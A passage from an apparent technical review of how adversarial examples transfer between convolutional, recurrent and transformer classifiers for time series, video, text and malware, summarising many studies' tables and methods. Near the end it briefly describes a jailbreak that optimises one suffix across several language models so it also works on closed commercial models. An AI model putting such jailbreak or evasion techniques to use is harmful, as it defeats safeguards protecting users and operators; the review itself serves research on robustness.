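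TSA-STAT's results count against a strong version of the claim. A CNN trained without any help from the target made an LSTM predict the chosen class at least half the time on six of nine datasets. The cricket results are the most convincing because the guessing rate is low and reversing a signal is not an obvious way to turn one class into another. However, Ding and colleagues limited each reading's change to 0.3, while TSA-STAT has no such limit. Surrogates could be poor at finding small perturbations that transfer but still be good at finding large ones. Running both attacks on the same networks and datasets, with the same limit on the changes, would settle much of the disagreement.

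### One-sided transfer without a recurrent network

*Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, by Cheng, Yu and Follum, gives a better idea of how much transfer varies when every network is convolutional. They used 1,204 recordings from sensors on the western US transmission grid. Each lasts 12 seconds and shows a line event, a generator event, an oscillation or normal operation. They trained five networks originally designed for images and tested transfer between them in every direction. The table gives some of the results for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary.

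| Network A | Network B | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 64.38% | 28.77% |
| ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 49.89% | 12.42% |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 37.68% | 30.43% |
| VGG-13 | MobileNetV2 | 24.84% | 9.31% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 34.16% | 29.81% |

Transfer can be one-sided without a recurrent network. No pair here combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one, but transfer between ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 is four times as strong in one direction as in the other. The two ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, show a gap of more than 35 percentage points between the two directions.

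MobileNetV2 is a particularly poor source. Its DeepFool examples fooled the other four networks 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 45.6% for ResNet-18's. The attack on MobileNetV2 itself succeeded 99.58% of the time, so failure to fool the source doesn't explain the poor transfer. Using MobileNetV2 as the only convolutional source could easily mislead researchers into concluding that CNNs make bad surrogates.

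Cheng and colleagues call their own attack "ensemble-based", but it doesn't combine several source models. At each step it adds a gradient estimated by querying the target, g₁, to one taken from a single surrogate, g₂:

g = g₁/‖g₁‖ + e⁻ᵏ · g₂/‖g₂‖

At the first step (k = 0), the surrogate has the same weight as the queries. Its weight falls to 37% of that at the second step and 14% at the third. After that the attack depends almost entirely on queries, so its success rates don't measure transfer alone.

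Comparing the attack with BitSchedule, the query method it builds on, still shows what the surrogate adds. Both attacks could use up to 1,000 queries, and the surrogate was ResNet-18.

| Target | BitSchedule alone | With the surrogate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 42.65% | 47.01% | 4.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 57.55% | 64.59% | 7.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.57% | 36.23% | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.65% | 63.35% | 20.7 |

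The surrogate helped most against ResNet-50, the target most similar to it. This fits the transfer results, in which ResNet-18's examples also worked best on ResNet-50. A few good steps at the start can evidently save the attacker many queries, but only if the two networks are similar enough. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether a convolutional surrogate would also help against an LSTM.

### Attacks that use the target's own gradients

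Two newer studies include both convolutional and recurrent classifiers, but their main methods don't test transfer between them. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on a CNN, a recurrent network with attention, a transformer and a state-space model (S4), using six UCR datasets. Each network is attacked directly, so no adversarial series made for one is tested on another.

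To make attacks harder to detect, the researchers trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell attacked series from clean ones, then built attacks to fool both it and the classifier. Ordinary iterative FGSM averaged 0.861 on a measure of damage to the classifier but only 0.239 on a measure of how often the discriminator erred. Adding the discriminator's loss to the attack changed these scores to 0.744 and 0.878. Most of the damage to the classifier therefore remains when the attack is also designed to avoid detection.

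It's unclear how this would affect transfer. The discriminator always had the same type of architecture as the classifier, so the extra loss might tie the perturbation more closely to that type, but it could also remove quirks that work on only one network. Sokerin and colleagues suggest combining gradients from several models in future work, which they expect to make attacks generalise better.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train a generator network G to produce perturbations in one pass:

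δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function keeps every change within the budget while letting gradients through during training. When the attack runs, the sign function replaces tanh, so each reading moves by the full ε, as in FGSM. The attack is fast because it no longer has to compute the target's gradients for each series.

Baronov and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, but their basic generator learns by passing gradients through the target. A second version learns to reproduce perturbations that iterative FGSM has already made on the target. This is also distillation, but it copies the attack, while Karim and colleagues' student copied the classifier. Both versions depend on the target's gradients at some stage, so success against that target isn't transfer. A direct test of transfer would train one generator on a CNN and another on an LSTM, then run each against the other network.

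## Video classifiers with and without recurrent layers

The networks in the earlier sections mostly take the raw series as input, but many video classifiers work in two stages. An image network, called the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers (its features). An LSTM or GRU then processes those lists in order, without receiving the pixels themselves.

The other common design convolves over space and time together. For example, a filter covering 3 × 3 pixels across 3 frames combines values from 27 positions, so it can respond to movement as well as shape. I3D uses this design, extending the two-dimensional filters of an image network along the time axis.

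### A transfer table with two readings

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) compared both designs in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, using UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 human actions. They tested transfer between an LSTM, a GRU, an RNN without gates, I3D and the image network Inception-v3. Their attack, DeepSAVA, searches for the frames that most influence the source model, shifts some pixels slightly, as a shaking camera would, and adds noise. For the transfer test, it changed seven of the 40 frames in each video.

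It is unclear whether the rows or the columns of their results table are the source models. The text says the rows are, but it also concludes that attacks from the LSTM and GRU fool the plain RNN, that I3D is the hardest target, and that attacks transfer better from convolutional to recurrent networks than the reverse. All three conclusions are true only if the columns are the sources.

One outside result supports the stated labels. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) found the plain RNN harder to fool than the LSTM or GRU, and Mu and colleagues' table would show the same if its rows were the sources. Still, the three conclusions are less likely to be wrong than the one label, so the table below treats the original columns as sources. If that is a mistake, the direction of the asymmetry reverses.

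Each cell gives DeepSAVA's success rate, then that of an older attack by Wei, Zhu and Su. The last row is calculated from the networks' reported training accuracy. For I3D, that accuracy comes from *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformation*, the conference version of the paper.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: plain RNN | Target: GRU | Target: Inception-v3 | Target: I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
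| LSTM | – | 100% / 100% | 84.8% / 79.3% | 24.4% / 23.0% | 10.1% / 6.6% |
| Plain RNN | 41.4% / 34.4% | – | 56.0% / 40.7% | 26.7% / 22.8% | 9.5% / 7.0% |
| GRU | 85.3% / 64.4% | 100% / 100% | – | 31.0% / 22.9% | 8.6% / 7.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 52.2% / 50.0% | 82.4% / 71.7% | 51.1% / 50.0% | – | 14.1% / 13.0% |
| I3D | 54.6% / 53.5% | 64.0% / 60.5% | 49.6% / 42.7% | 37.8% / 33.6% | – |
| Error without an attack | 26.0% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 5.1% |

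DeepSAVA examples made on the two convolutional networks fooled the recurrent ones 59% of the time on average, compared with 18% in the other direction. Part of this gap comes from I3D, which was hard to fool with examples from any other model. Even examples from Inception-v3, which is also convolutional, fooled it only 14.1% of the time.

I3D isn't robust in general, though. In a white-box test, changing one well-chosen frame fooled it 99.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the LSTM. If vulnerability to white-box attacks determined how easily transferred examples fool a model, I3D should have been an easy target.

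Ordinary mistakes may account for some of the other figures. Mu and colleagues don't say whether they left out videos that the target already misclassified. If they kept them, the rates of 24% to 31% against Inception-v3 are close to its error rate without an attack, and attacks from the recurrent models may not have transferred to it at all. Attacks from convolutional networks, however, fooled the LSTM and GRU at about twice their ordinary error rates.

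The plain RNN was the easiest target and a poor source. Mu and colleagues attribute its weakness as a target to its low accuracy. It may be a poor source because it is so easy to fool. In the one-frame tests, successful attacks averaged only 6 to 11 of the 100 allowed steps, which suggests that DeepSAVA stops once it fools the source. An easily fooled source would then yield small perturbations, which are less likely to fool other models.

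Perturbation size can't explain everything, because I3D was a better source than the plain RNN despite needing little distortion. When the attack changed only the first frame, successful examples had an average distortion of 0.027 on I3D, 0.040 on the LSTM and 0.052 on Inception-v3. (The measure compares local brightness, contrast and structure.)

### One encoder behind three recurrent networks

All three recurrent networks use features from Inception-v3. The instructions for the *DeepSAVA* code, by Mu, Ruan and colleagues, describe the same procedure for an adversarially trained version, in which the features are extracted first and the LSTM is then trained on them. The attacker changes pixels, so every perturbation passes through the encoder before it reaches a recurrent layer. Adversarial examples made for the LSTM or the GRU fooled the other about 85% of the time, but this may be due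 to the shared encoder rather than a weakness that recurrent layers share.

A shared encoder can align the gradients of two networks whose recurrent layers have nothing in common. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the video v is

∇ᵥJ = Dᵀ∇_f J

where ∇_f J is the gradient with respect to the features and D holds the encoder's slopes, meaning how fast each feature changes with each pixel. Both networks have the same D.

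Suppose an LSTM and a GRU share an encoder that multiplies one pixel by 10 to get its first feature and copies a second pixel to get its second. For some video, the LSTM's gradient with respect to the two features is (1, 1) and the GRU's is (1, −1). These gradients are at right angles, so an attack on the features themselves would not transfer. With respect to the pixels, the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. A pixel attack would transfer almost perfectly because the encoder is much more sensitive to the first pixel than to the second.

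In Mu and colleagues' experiment, the plain RNN also used the shared encoder, but its adversarial examples fooled the LSTM only 41.4% of the time. The recurrent layer, or how far the attack went on each source model, must therefore also matter. Examples from the standalone Inception-v3 classifier, which has the same design as the encoder, fooled the LSTM 52.2% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether this classifier's weights were trained separately. If they were, some of the drop from 85% could be due to not sharing the encoder.

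Wei, Zhu and Su also put recurrent layers on top of an image network, but they included a useful control, a version that replaces the recurrent layer with an average of the features over all frames. They altered the first 20 of 40 frames and tested transfer in every direction on UCF101. The diagonal gives the white-box results.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: plain RNN | Target: GRU | Target: averaging |
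|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 84.1% | 97.1% | 76.8% |
| Plain RNN | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 71.0% |
| GRU | 92.4% | 81.8% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Averaging | 96.8% | 84.1% | 95.2% | 87.3% |

Adversarial videos made on a classifier with no recurrent layer fooled the LSTM slightly more often than videos made on the GRU did. They fooled the GRU nearly as often as videos made on the LSTM did. High transfer between an LSTM and a GRU therefore doesn't require a weakness specific to recurrence. However, the rates are too close to 100% to rank the source models.

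In the journal paper *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) describe DeepSAVA's transfer across time-series models as favourable. The same confound applies if those models share an encoder. A cleaner test would train a separate encoder for each recurrent network, preferably with a different design, and measure how much of the 85% remains.

### Attacking the encoder alone

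*Bayesian selective scan for robust long-horizon action recognition via reliability-aware discretization* (Wang, 2026) tests how much damage an attack can do without using the layers that handle time. Wang trained state-space models on features that ResNet-50, an image network, extracted from videos in Something-Something V2, a dataset in which the order of events often determines the action. Wang then generated perturbations on the visual encoder alone and applied them to the full model.

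The table compares the encoder attacks with white-box PGD on the full model. BayesMamba, Wang's own model, updates its state less when a frame seems unreliable. The last column is the accuracy lost to the encoder attack divided by the accuracy lost to the white-box attack.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Encoder attack | White-box PGD | Share of white-box damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard state-space model | 68.2% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 0.66 |
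| BayesMamba | 68.7% | 38.5% | 19.8% | 0.62 |

An attack that ignored the state-space layers did about two thirds as much damage as one that used the gradients of the whole model. Two video classifiers with the same encoder could therefore share much of their vulnerability even if one had an LSTM on top and the other a convolutional layer.

This is only partly a transfer attack, because the encoder appears to be the target's own, and Wang trained it together with the state-space layers. An attacker with a different encoder would probably do less damage. According to the paper's text, BayesMamba's advantage over the standard model is smaller under the encoder attack than under the white-box attack, but the reported accuracies show the opposite, with an advantage of 3.5 percentage points under the encoder attack and 1.6 under the white-box attack.

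### How a change to a few frames spreads

Recurrence does matter when the attacker changes only part of a video. Wei, Zhu and Su looked for perturbations that fool a classifier while leaving most frames untouched. Their attack penalises the sum of the perturbation's length in each frame:

‖E‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂

Here Eₜ is the change to frame t. Suppose one attack changes a single frame by a length of 2, and another changes four frames by a length of 1 each. Both changes have an overall Euclidean length of 2, but the penalty is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The penalty therefore favours larger changes to fewer frames.

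When the researchers applied this penalty, the perturbations were strongest in the early frames and shrank almost to zero by the end. The network still mislabeled the later frames because its state carried the effect forward. The researchers then perturbed only the first eight frames. In three of their four examples, the label stayed wrong through the 32 clean frames that followed. In the fourth, the label was correct again for the last four frames, so the effect faded as it did in the GRU example near the start.

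Their quantitative test shows how few frames an attacker needs. The strength column gives the average change per pixel.

| Frames changed, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Perturbation strength |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

An attacker who changes fewer frames has to change them much more strongly. Even so, Wei, Zhu and Su report that people couldn't see the change when the attack altered only one frame.

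Wang's experiments show a similar effect in state-space models, using motion blur instead of an attack. The blur covered 30% of each video. Over the next 64 frames, the standard model was wrong 41% of the time and BayesMamba 19%. These figures include any mistakes the models would have made without the blur.

A convolutional target with a limited time span, like the TCN described earlier, restricts how far such a change can spread. If each output depends on the current frame and the four before it, changing the first eight frames can affect only the outputs for frames 1 to 12. Averaging over the whole video then weakens the attack by including 28 unaffected outputs, and a network that uses only the last output is not affected at all.

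Wei, Zhu and Su's averaging network has no memory, because it computes each frame's features from that frame alone. Attacks made using the recurrent networks fooled it 67% to 77% of the time, less often than they fooled any recurrent target. The researchers attribute this to its lack of memory. It was also somewhat harder to attack directly. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives 0.76 to 0.88 for the averaging network, compared with 0.86 to 0.97 between different recurrent networks. Memory therefore seems to help the attacker, but only modestly when half of the frames are altered.

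Changing a single frame was enough to fool I3D, so a short time span is probably not what protects it. DeepSAVA fooled I3D 47.6% of the time when it always changed the first frame, and 99.9% of the time when it could search for the best one. The choice of frame mattered much less for the LSTM, where the two rates were 56.2% and 57.2%.

The search mostly picked frames near the start of the video for the LSTM, while their position varied for the convolutional networks. An attack made on the LSTM may therefore miss the frames that I3D depends on, whereas a frame chosen for I3D still enters the LSTM's state whatever its position. Attacks could then transfer better from I3D to the LSTM than in the other direction, even if the two networks' gradients were well aligned on every frame. This could be tested by using the same seven frames for attacks on every source model.

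### Networks that rely on different moments

Convolutional networks also differ from each other in which frames they rely on. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, measured this for six networks on 400 clips from Kinetics-400, another collection of human actions. They ranked the frames by how much each one mattered to each network, estimated for example by blanking it out and recording the rise in the loss. They found low correlations between the networks' rankings.

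Their attack tries to avoid depending on one network's preferred moments. It shifts the clip forwards and backwards in time, computes the gradient for each shifted copy, moves the gradients back into the original order and takes a weighted average:

g = Σᵢ wᵢ · shift₋ᵢ( ∇ₓ J(f(shiftᵢ(x + δ)), y) )

Here δ is the current perturbation and i runs from −7 to 7, so each step uses 15 copies. Frames shifted past one end of the clip wrap around to the other. The weights wᵢ are largest for small shifts.

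This temporal translation usually improved transfer. On Kinetics-400, a ten-step attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, fooled unseen networks 40.6% of the time, and adding the shifts raised the rate to 63.5%. On UCF101, the rate rose from 33.6% to 44.8%. But the shifts barely helped when the source was TPN-101, a network designed to handle actions at different speeds. Wei, Chen and colleagues infer that TPN-101 is less sensitive to the timing of particular frames.

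Differences in timing could explain the gain, but so could averaging gradients over several copies, which can remove quirks of the source model. Summing over overlapping windows may have done the same in the forecasting experiments. But the type of shift mattered. With another source, NL-101, a ten-step attack succeeded 43.4% of the time with small shifts but only 23.3% when the frames moved to random positions.

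All six networks were convolutional, with a smaller and a larger version of each of three designs (non-local networks, SlowFast and TPN). The low agreement between their rankings of which frames matter is therefore not evidence of a difference between convolutional and recurrent networks. To test whether recurrence lowers agreement further, researchers would need to compare an LSTM's frame ranking with I3D's and check whether the two differ more than the rankings of two convolutional networks do.

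## Text classification with 63 models

Most comparisons so far use one trained network of each kind, so luck in training could explain many of the differences in transfer. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, reduced that problem by training 63 text classifiers and testing transfer between every pair.

The 63 models are 18 LSTMs, 18 bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs, which read the text forwards and backwards), 24 CNNs and three versions of BERT, a transformer pre-trained on a large amount of general text. The recurrent networks have one, two or four layers, and some of the CNNs have six. Each depth comes with six kinds of input. Four use whole words and differ only in the starting values of the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. These values are either random or taken from the pre-trained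 embeddings GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The fifth kind uses single characters, and the sixth combines words and characters through ELMo, a pre-trained language model.

Yuan and colleagues trained every classifier on two datasets. AG News has 120,000 training articles of about 40 words each, on four topics. MR is less than a tenth the size and contains film reviews of about 20 words each, labelled positive or negative. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 test texts, then tried 500 of the successful adversarial texts on the other models.

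### Swapping words instead of adding noise

Slightly changing a pixel's value gives another valid pixel, but slightly changing a word's embedding usually doesn't give the embedding of another word. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that moving to the nearest word can change the meaning. For example, "cheaper" is one of the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe. Attackers therefore usually replace whole words with synonyms, and they limit how many words they change instead of how much each value changes.

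Gradients can still help to choose the swaps. The attack in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) estimates the effect of replacing word w with ŵ as

(ŵ − w) · ∇_w J

where w and ŵ stand for the two embeddings. This is the first-order formula from earlier, except that the attacker can choose only from a short list of steps.

Yuan and colleagues used two attacks that need only the source model's output scores. Both replace words with synonyms of the same part of speech from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

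The first attack, probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), finds the synonym for each word that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It also measures the word's saliency, which is how far that probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. PWWS multiplies the two reductions to score each word, then replaces words from the highest score down until the source model misclassifies the text. For example, a word with a saliency of 0.3 and a best synonym that lowers the probability by 0.2 scores 0.06. PWWS replaces it before a word with a saliency of 0.1 and a best synonym that lowers the probability by 0.25, which scores 0.025. Yang and colleagues object that the ranking never changes during the attack, although the highest-ranked words may not be the most damaging combination.

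The second is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered texts, favours those that mislead the source model most, combines pairs of them and makes further swaps. It is slower than PWWS but more effective. Used directly on the 63 models with AG News, it needed about 381 queries per text and succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 176 queries and 69.1% for PWWS.

Because neither attack uses gradients, vanishing gradients shouldn't make an LSTM a poor source here, as they might under FGSM.

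### Similar rates in both directions

The table gives the average transfer rates between architectures for PWWS on AG News.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Crossing between an LSTM and a CNN lowers transfer by about 10 percentage points in either direction, averaged over 432 pairs of networks per direction. The strongly one-sided transfer in the movement data doesn't appear here.

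Adversarial texts transfer better from BERT to LSTMs and CNNs than in the other direction, mainly because BERT is harder to fool. Texts made on BERT fool LSTMs and CNNs about as often as those networks fool each other, while BERT resists texts made on any of the three. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT's predictions depend on more of the words in a text, so replacing a few does less harm. They also conclude that texts made on BERT transfer slightly worse than others, but in this table such texts fool LSTMs slightly more often than texts made on CNNs do. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced another word-swapping attack, TextFooler, tested BERT, a CNN and an LSTM and found that texts made on BERT transferred best.

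*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* reports CNN and LSTM results very different from those of the 63-model study. It also tested PWWS on AG News, but with one CNN, one LSTM and one BiLSTM. The last column gives normalised transfer, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Source → target | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy on transferred texts | Accuracy under direct attack | Normalised transfer |
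|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | 90.5% | 70.5% | 30.0% | 0.33 |
| LSTM → CNN | 87.5% | 83.0% | 37.5% | 0.09 |
| CNN → BiLSTM | 88.5% | 70.0% | 29.0% | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM → CNN | 87.5% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 0.15 |
| LSTM → BiLSTM | 88.5% | 67.5% | 29.0% | 0.35 |
| BiLSTM → LSTM | 90.5% | 67.5% | 30.0% | 0.38 |

In this test, adversarial texts made on the CNN transfer to the LSTM much better than texts made on the LSTM transfer to the CNN, even after normalising. The other four attacks in the paper show a gap in the same direction, but all five used the same three networks and 200 texts, so they aren't independent confirmations. The paper also doesn't test the CNN on texts made on a second CNN. If those had also done little harm, the explanation would be that this CNN is hard to fool with transferred texts. Yuan and colleagues' averages suggest that the gap comes from these three networks or their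 designs rather than from a general difference between convolution and recurrence.

Yang and colleagues' transfer test was better designed to separate these explanations. They used questions from Yahoo! Answers to make 1,000 adversarial texts on a word-based CNN, then tried them on an LSTM and three altered versions of the CNN. They present the results in a chart, and their discussion compares attack methods, not target architectures.

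### What each change costs

Yuan and colleagues compared factors by changing one at a time and measuring how far the transfer rate fell below each target's same-architecture baseline. For example, a rate of 70% against a baseline of 90% is a shortfall of 20 points.

The table gives the average shortfalls in percentage points.

| What differs from the target | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
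|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation means how a model divides text into units such as words or characters, and it matters most in every column. Architecture comes second.

The 19.7-point shortfall for architecture is about twice the drop in the previous table because the two calculations hold different things constant. The 44.8% average for transfer between LSTMs includes pairs in which one model reads words and the other reads characters, which lowers the average. The shortfalls come from comparing models that differ in only one factor, so they isolate the effect of architecture better.

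The baselines are rough estimates because each comes from only two copies of a model. In the full results, adversarial texts made on a four-layer BiLSTM with fastText embeddings fooled another copy of the same design 54% of the time and a one-layer version 67% of the time. Testing more copies of each design would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

Under the genetic attack, the shortfalls are between 4 and 11 times smaller. The attack may exploit more widely shared weaknesses, or its texts may rarely transfer even between two copies of the same model. In the second case, all the shortfalls would be small because a shortfall can't be larger than the baseline. Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it would help to separate the two explanations.

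### Why a shared vocabulary matters more

One set of results shows the effect of tokenisation clearly. The source is a four-layer CNN that uses word2vec embeddings.

| Four-layer target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Second copy of the source model | 67% |
| BiLSTM with the same word embeddings | 41% |
| CNN that reads characters | 22% |
| BiLSTM that reads characters | 22% |

Changing the architecture lowers the transfer rate by 26 points, while switching the input from words to characters lowers it by 45. If the target takes characters as input, whether it is convolutional makes no difference. Some of the 45-point drop is due to the robustness of character-based targets, since even texts made on character-based models fooled other character-based models only 38.6% of the time on average.

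A likely reason is that a word-based model has a fixed vocabulary and treats every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Yuan and colleagues measured how much each replacement for "Storage" in a news headline affected the 21 shallowest models in the pool (one-layer networks plus the three versions of BERT). In each of the 12 word-based models, five of the eight replacements ("entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing") had the same effect to two decimal places. Those words were probably missing from the vocabulary, so substituting any of them was equivalent to deleting "Storage". The effects differed in character-based models, which take individual letters as input.

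An attack that exploits gaps in the vocabulary should work on any network with the same gaps, whether it is an LSTM or a CNN. A character-based network doesn't have those gaps, but it may be sensitive to unusual spellings that never reach a word-based network.

Shared pre-training has a similar effect. The next table gives average transfer rates by type of input, again for PWWS on AG News.

| Source input | Target: words, random embeddings | Target: characters | Target: ELMo | Target: BERT |
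|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random embeddings | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Characters | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts transfer between models with ELMo 67.9% of the time, even though about half of those pairs combine a CNN with a recurrent network. The shared image encoder had a similar effect in the video experiments. Switching from plain words to ELMo adds both character-level input and pre-training, so the tokenisation factor doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation.

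### Choosing sources that cover many targets

An attacker who doesn't know the target's design could use several source models. Yuan and colleagues decided which models to include, then averaged those models' output scores and attacked the average.

A second genetic algorithm chooses the set of source models. For each target in the pool, it finds the member of the set whose adversarial texts transfer best to that target. The set's score is the average of these best transfer rates over all targets. If the search covers more than one attack, the algorithm uses each member's lowest rate across the attacks. To create a new set, it merges two high-scoring sets, draws a set of the same size from the combined members, and sometimes replaces one model with another from the pool.

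This score is higher when the source models make up for each other's weaknesses. For PWWS on AG News, the best set of two was a four-layer LSTM with ELMo and a six-layer CNN with GloVe. The best set of six had two LSTMs, a BiLSTM, two CNNs and RoBERTa, one of the BERT models. Sets chosen by the algorithm usually transferred better than sets chosen by a senior researcher, especially when the sets were small. Adding models beyond six helped less and less. In some tests, the algorithm's sets beat the average same-architecture baseline, so an attacker can do better with a good mix of other models than with a single model that has the target's architecture.

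The comparison with the researcher slightly favours the algorithm, because the algorithm chose its sources using measured transfer rates to the same pool of models that Yuan and colleagues then used as targets. A real attacker wouldn't have those measurements.

### Rules that work without seeing the target

Yuan and colleagues also used the six-model ensemble to build a list of replacement rules. They tried every allowed swap in the training texts and measured how much it lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label and raised the scores for the others. They then averaged these changes over all the texts with the same label to set each rule's priority. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-priority rules that fitted it, changing at most 30% of the words.

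A second list of rules, made without a neural network, ranks swaps by how strongly each word is associated with each label in the training data. The table compares both lists with direct attacks on AG News.

| Method | Queries per text | All 63 models | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the ensemble | 0 | 69.0% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 33.0% |
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 45.1% | 39.7% | 19.7% |
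| PWWS on the target | 176 | 69.1% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 33.2% |
| Genetic attack on the target | 381 | 82.4% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 65.5% |

The ensemble's rules fooled the LSTM more often than PWWS did with direct access to the LSTM's outputs. They also did much better than ordinary PWWS texts transferred from one model to another. One reason may be that the rules keep replacing words up to the limit, while PWWS stops at the source model's first mistake, which is the weakness that Demontis and colleagues described.

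The rules don't fool every model on every text. Yuan and colleagues give three texts that fooled all 63 models. In one, a report on NASA's funding, the only change was replacing "cut" with "contract" in a phrase about reducing the agency's budget. The other two preserve the meaning less convincingly, since they change "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web".

Still, the word-count rules are strong evidence that some of the weakness comes from the training data. In MR, "toilet" is associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. This is probably an accident of a small dataset, but any network trained on it can learn the association. Replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" in a negative review then pushes both an LSTM and a CNN toward classifying it as positive. Such a word is a non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term.

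On MR, the word-count rules succeeded 79.0% of the time across all 63 models, compared with 87.7% for the ensemble's rules. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often random synonyms would have succeeded. The omission matters on MR because changing 30% of a 20-word review replaces six words, which could confuse a classifier even if the swaps were chosen badly.

The researchers also tested the approach on a new task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built a new ensemble and new rules, then attacked three models that were not used in the search. The rules succeeded 68.4% to 73.8% of the time. TextFooler succeeded 67.7% to 75.8% of the time but needed about 24 queries per text. This test is better evidence of transfer to unknown targets than the tests within the pool.

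### CNNs and LSTMs in newer text studies

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses an LSTM and a CNN, alongside BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Each target is attacked using an ensemble of the other four models. The method first changes more words than the limit allows, then restores the ones that matter least. It repeats this with different weights on the source models and sends the ten most promising texts to the target. An attack counts as successful if any of them works.

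On AG News, this method fooled the LSTM 63.2% of the time, the CNN 63.7% and BERT 58.8%. The ensemble's adversarial examples therefore worked about equally well against all three architectures, but the results can't show how well examples made with a CNN alone transfer to an LSTM.

When Liu and colleagues retested Yuan and colleagues' rules on AG News, the rules succeeded only 23.5% of the time on the LSTM and 22.2% on the CNN, even with ten attempts per text. The original rates were about 75%. The new test appears to allow changes to only 15% of the words, a stricter limit that probably explains part of the drop. The source ensemble and the trained targets also differed, which may have contributed.

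The method also selects for texts that remain damaging when some of the replaced words change again, which is meant to improve transfer. This is a discrete version of looking for a flat region of the loss. Leaving out this step made little difference on AG News, lowering the success rate against BERT from 58.8% to 58.4%.

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) includes a small test of transfer from BERT to a CNN trained on different data. Texts that TextFooler generated against BERT fooled the CNN 37.0% of the time in a task about toxic language, but only 4.4% to 6.8% of the time in tasks about disinformation, spam and sensitive information. So transfer between the same two architectures can vary about eightfold with the task and its data.

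Na and colleagues' own attack does better on most of these tasks, reaching 64.6% on sensitive information. However, it keeps only the first half of the text and generates the rest with GPT-2, a language model. If the resulting text no longer contains sensitive information, the CNN's changed answer may be correct.

CNNs are now a minor part of this work. Na and colleagues mainly target BERT and related models, and both groups also attack large language models used as classifiers. On AG News, Liu and colleagues' method fooled Llama-3-8B 38.7% of the time, Mistral-7B 41.6% and GPT-3.5 32.3%, although its source ensemble contained only much smaller models.

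Other researchers have moved from misclassification to jailbreaks, which make a language model produce responses it would normally refuse. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack that optimises one suffix on several language models at once. The suffix also works on commercial models whose parameters the attacker can't see.

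## Malware detection from system-call sequences

Some malware detectors run a program in a test environment and record its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file. These requests, called API calls, form a sequence of discrete symbols, like the words of a text. Deleting or replacing a call may break the program, so the two main attacks here only insert extra calls.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues used a GRU surrogate to attack 14 types of classifier in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017, revised 2018). The attack succeeded 100% of the time against a CNN and 99.99% of the time against an LSTM. Because the GRU was trained on the target's own labels and the attack checked the target's output again after every inserted call, the CNN result is not evidence of almost perfect transfer from a recurrent model to a convolutional one.

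### How the attack uses the target

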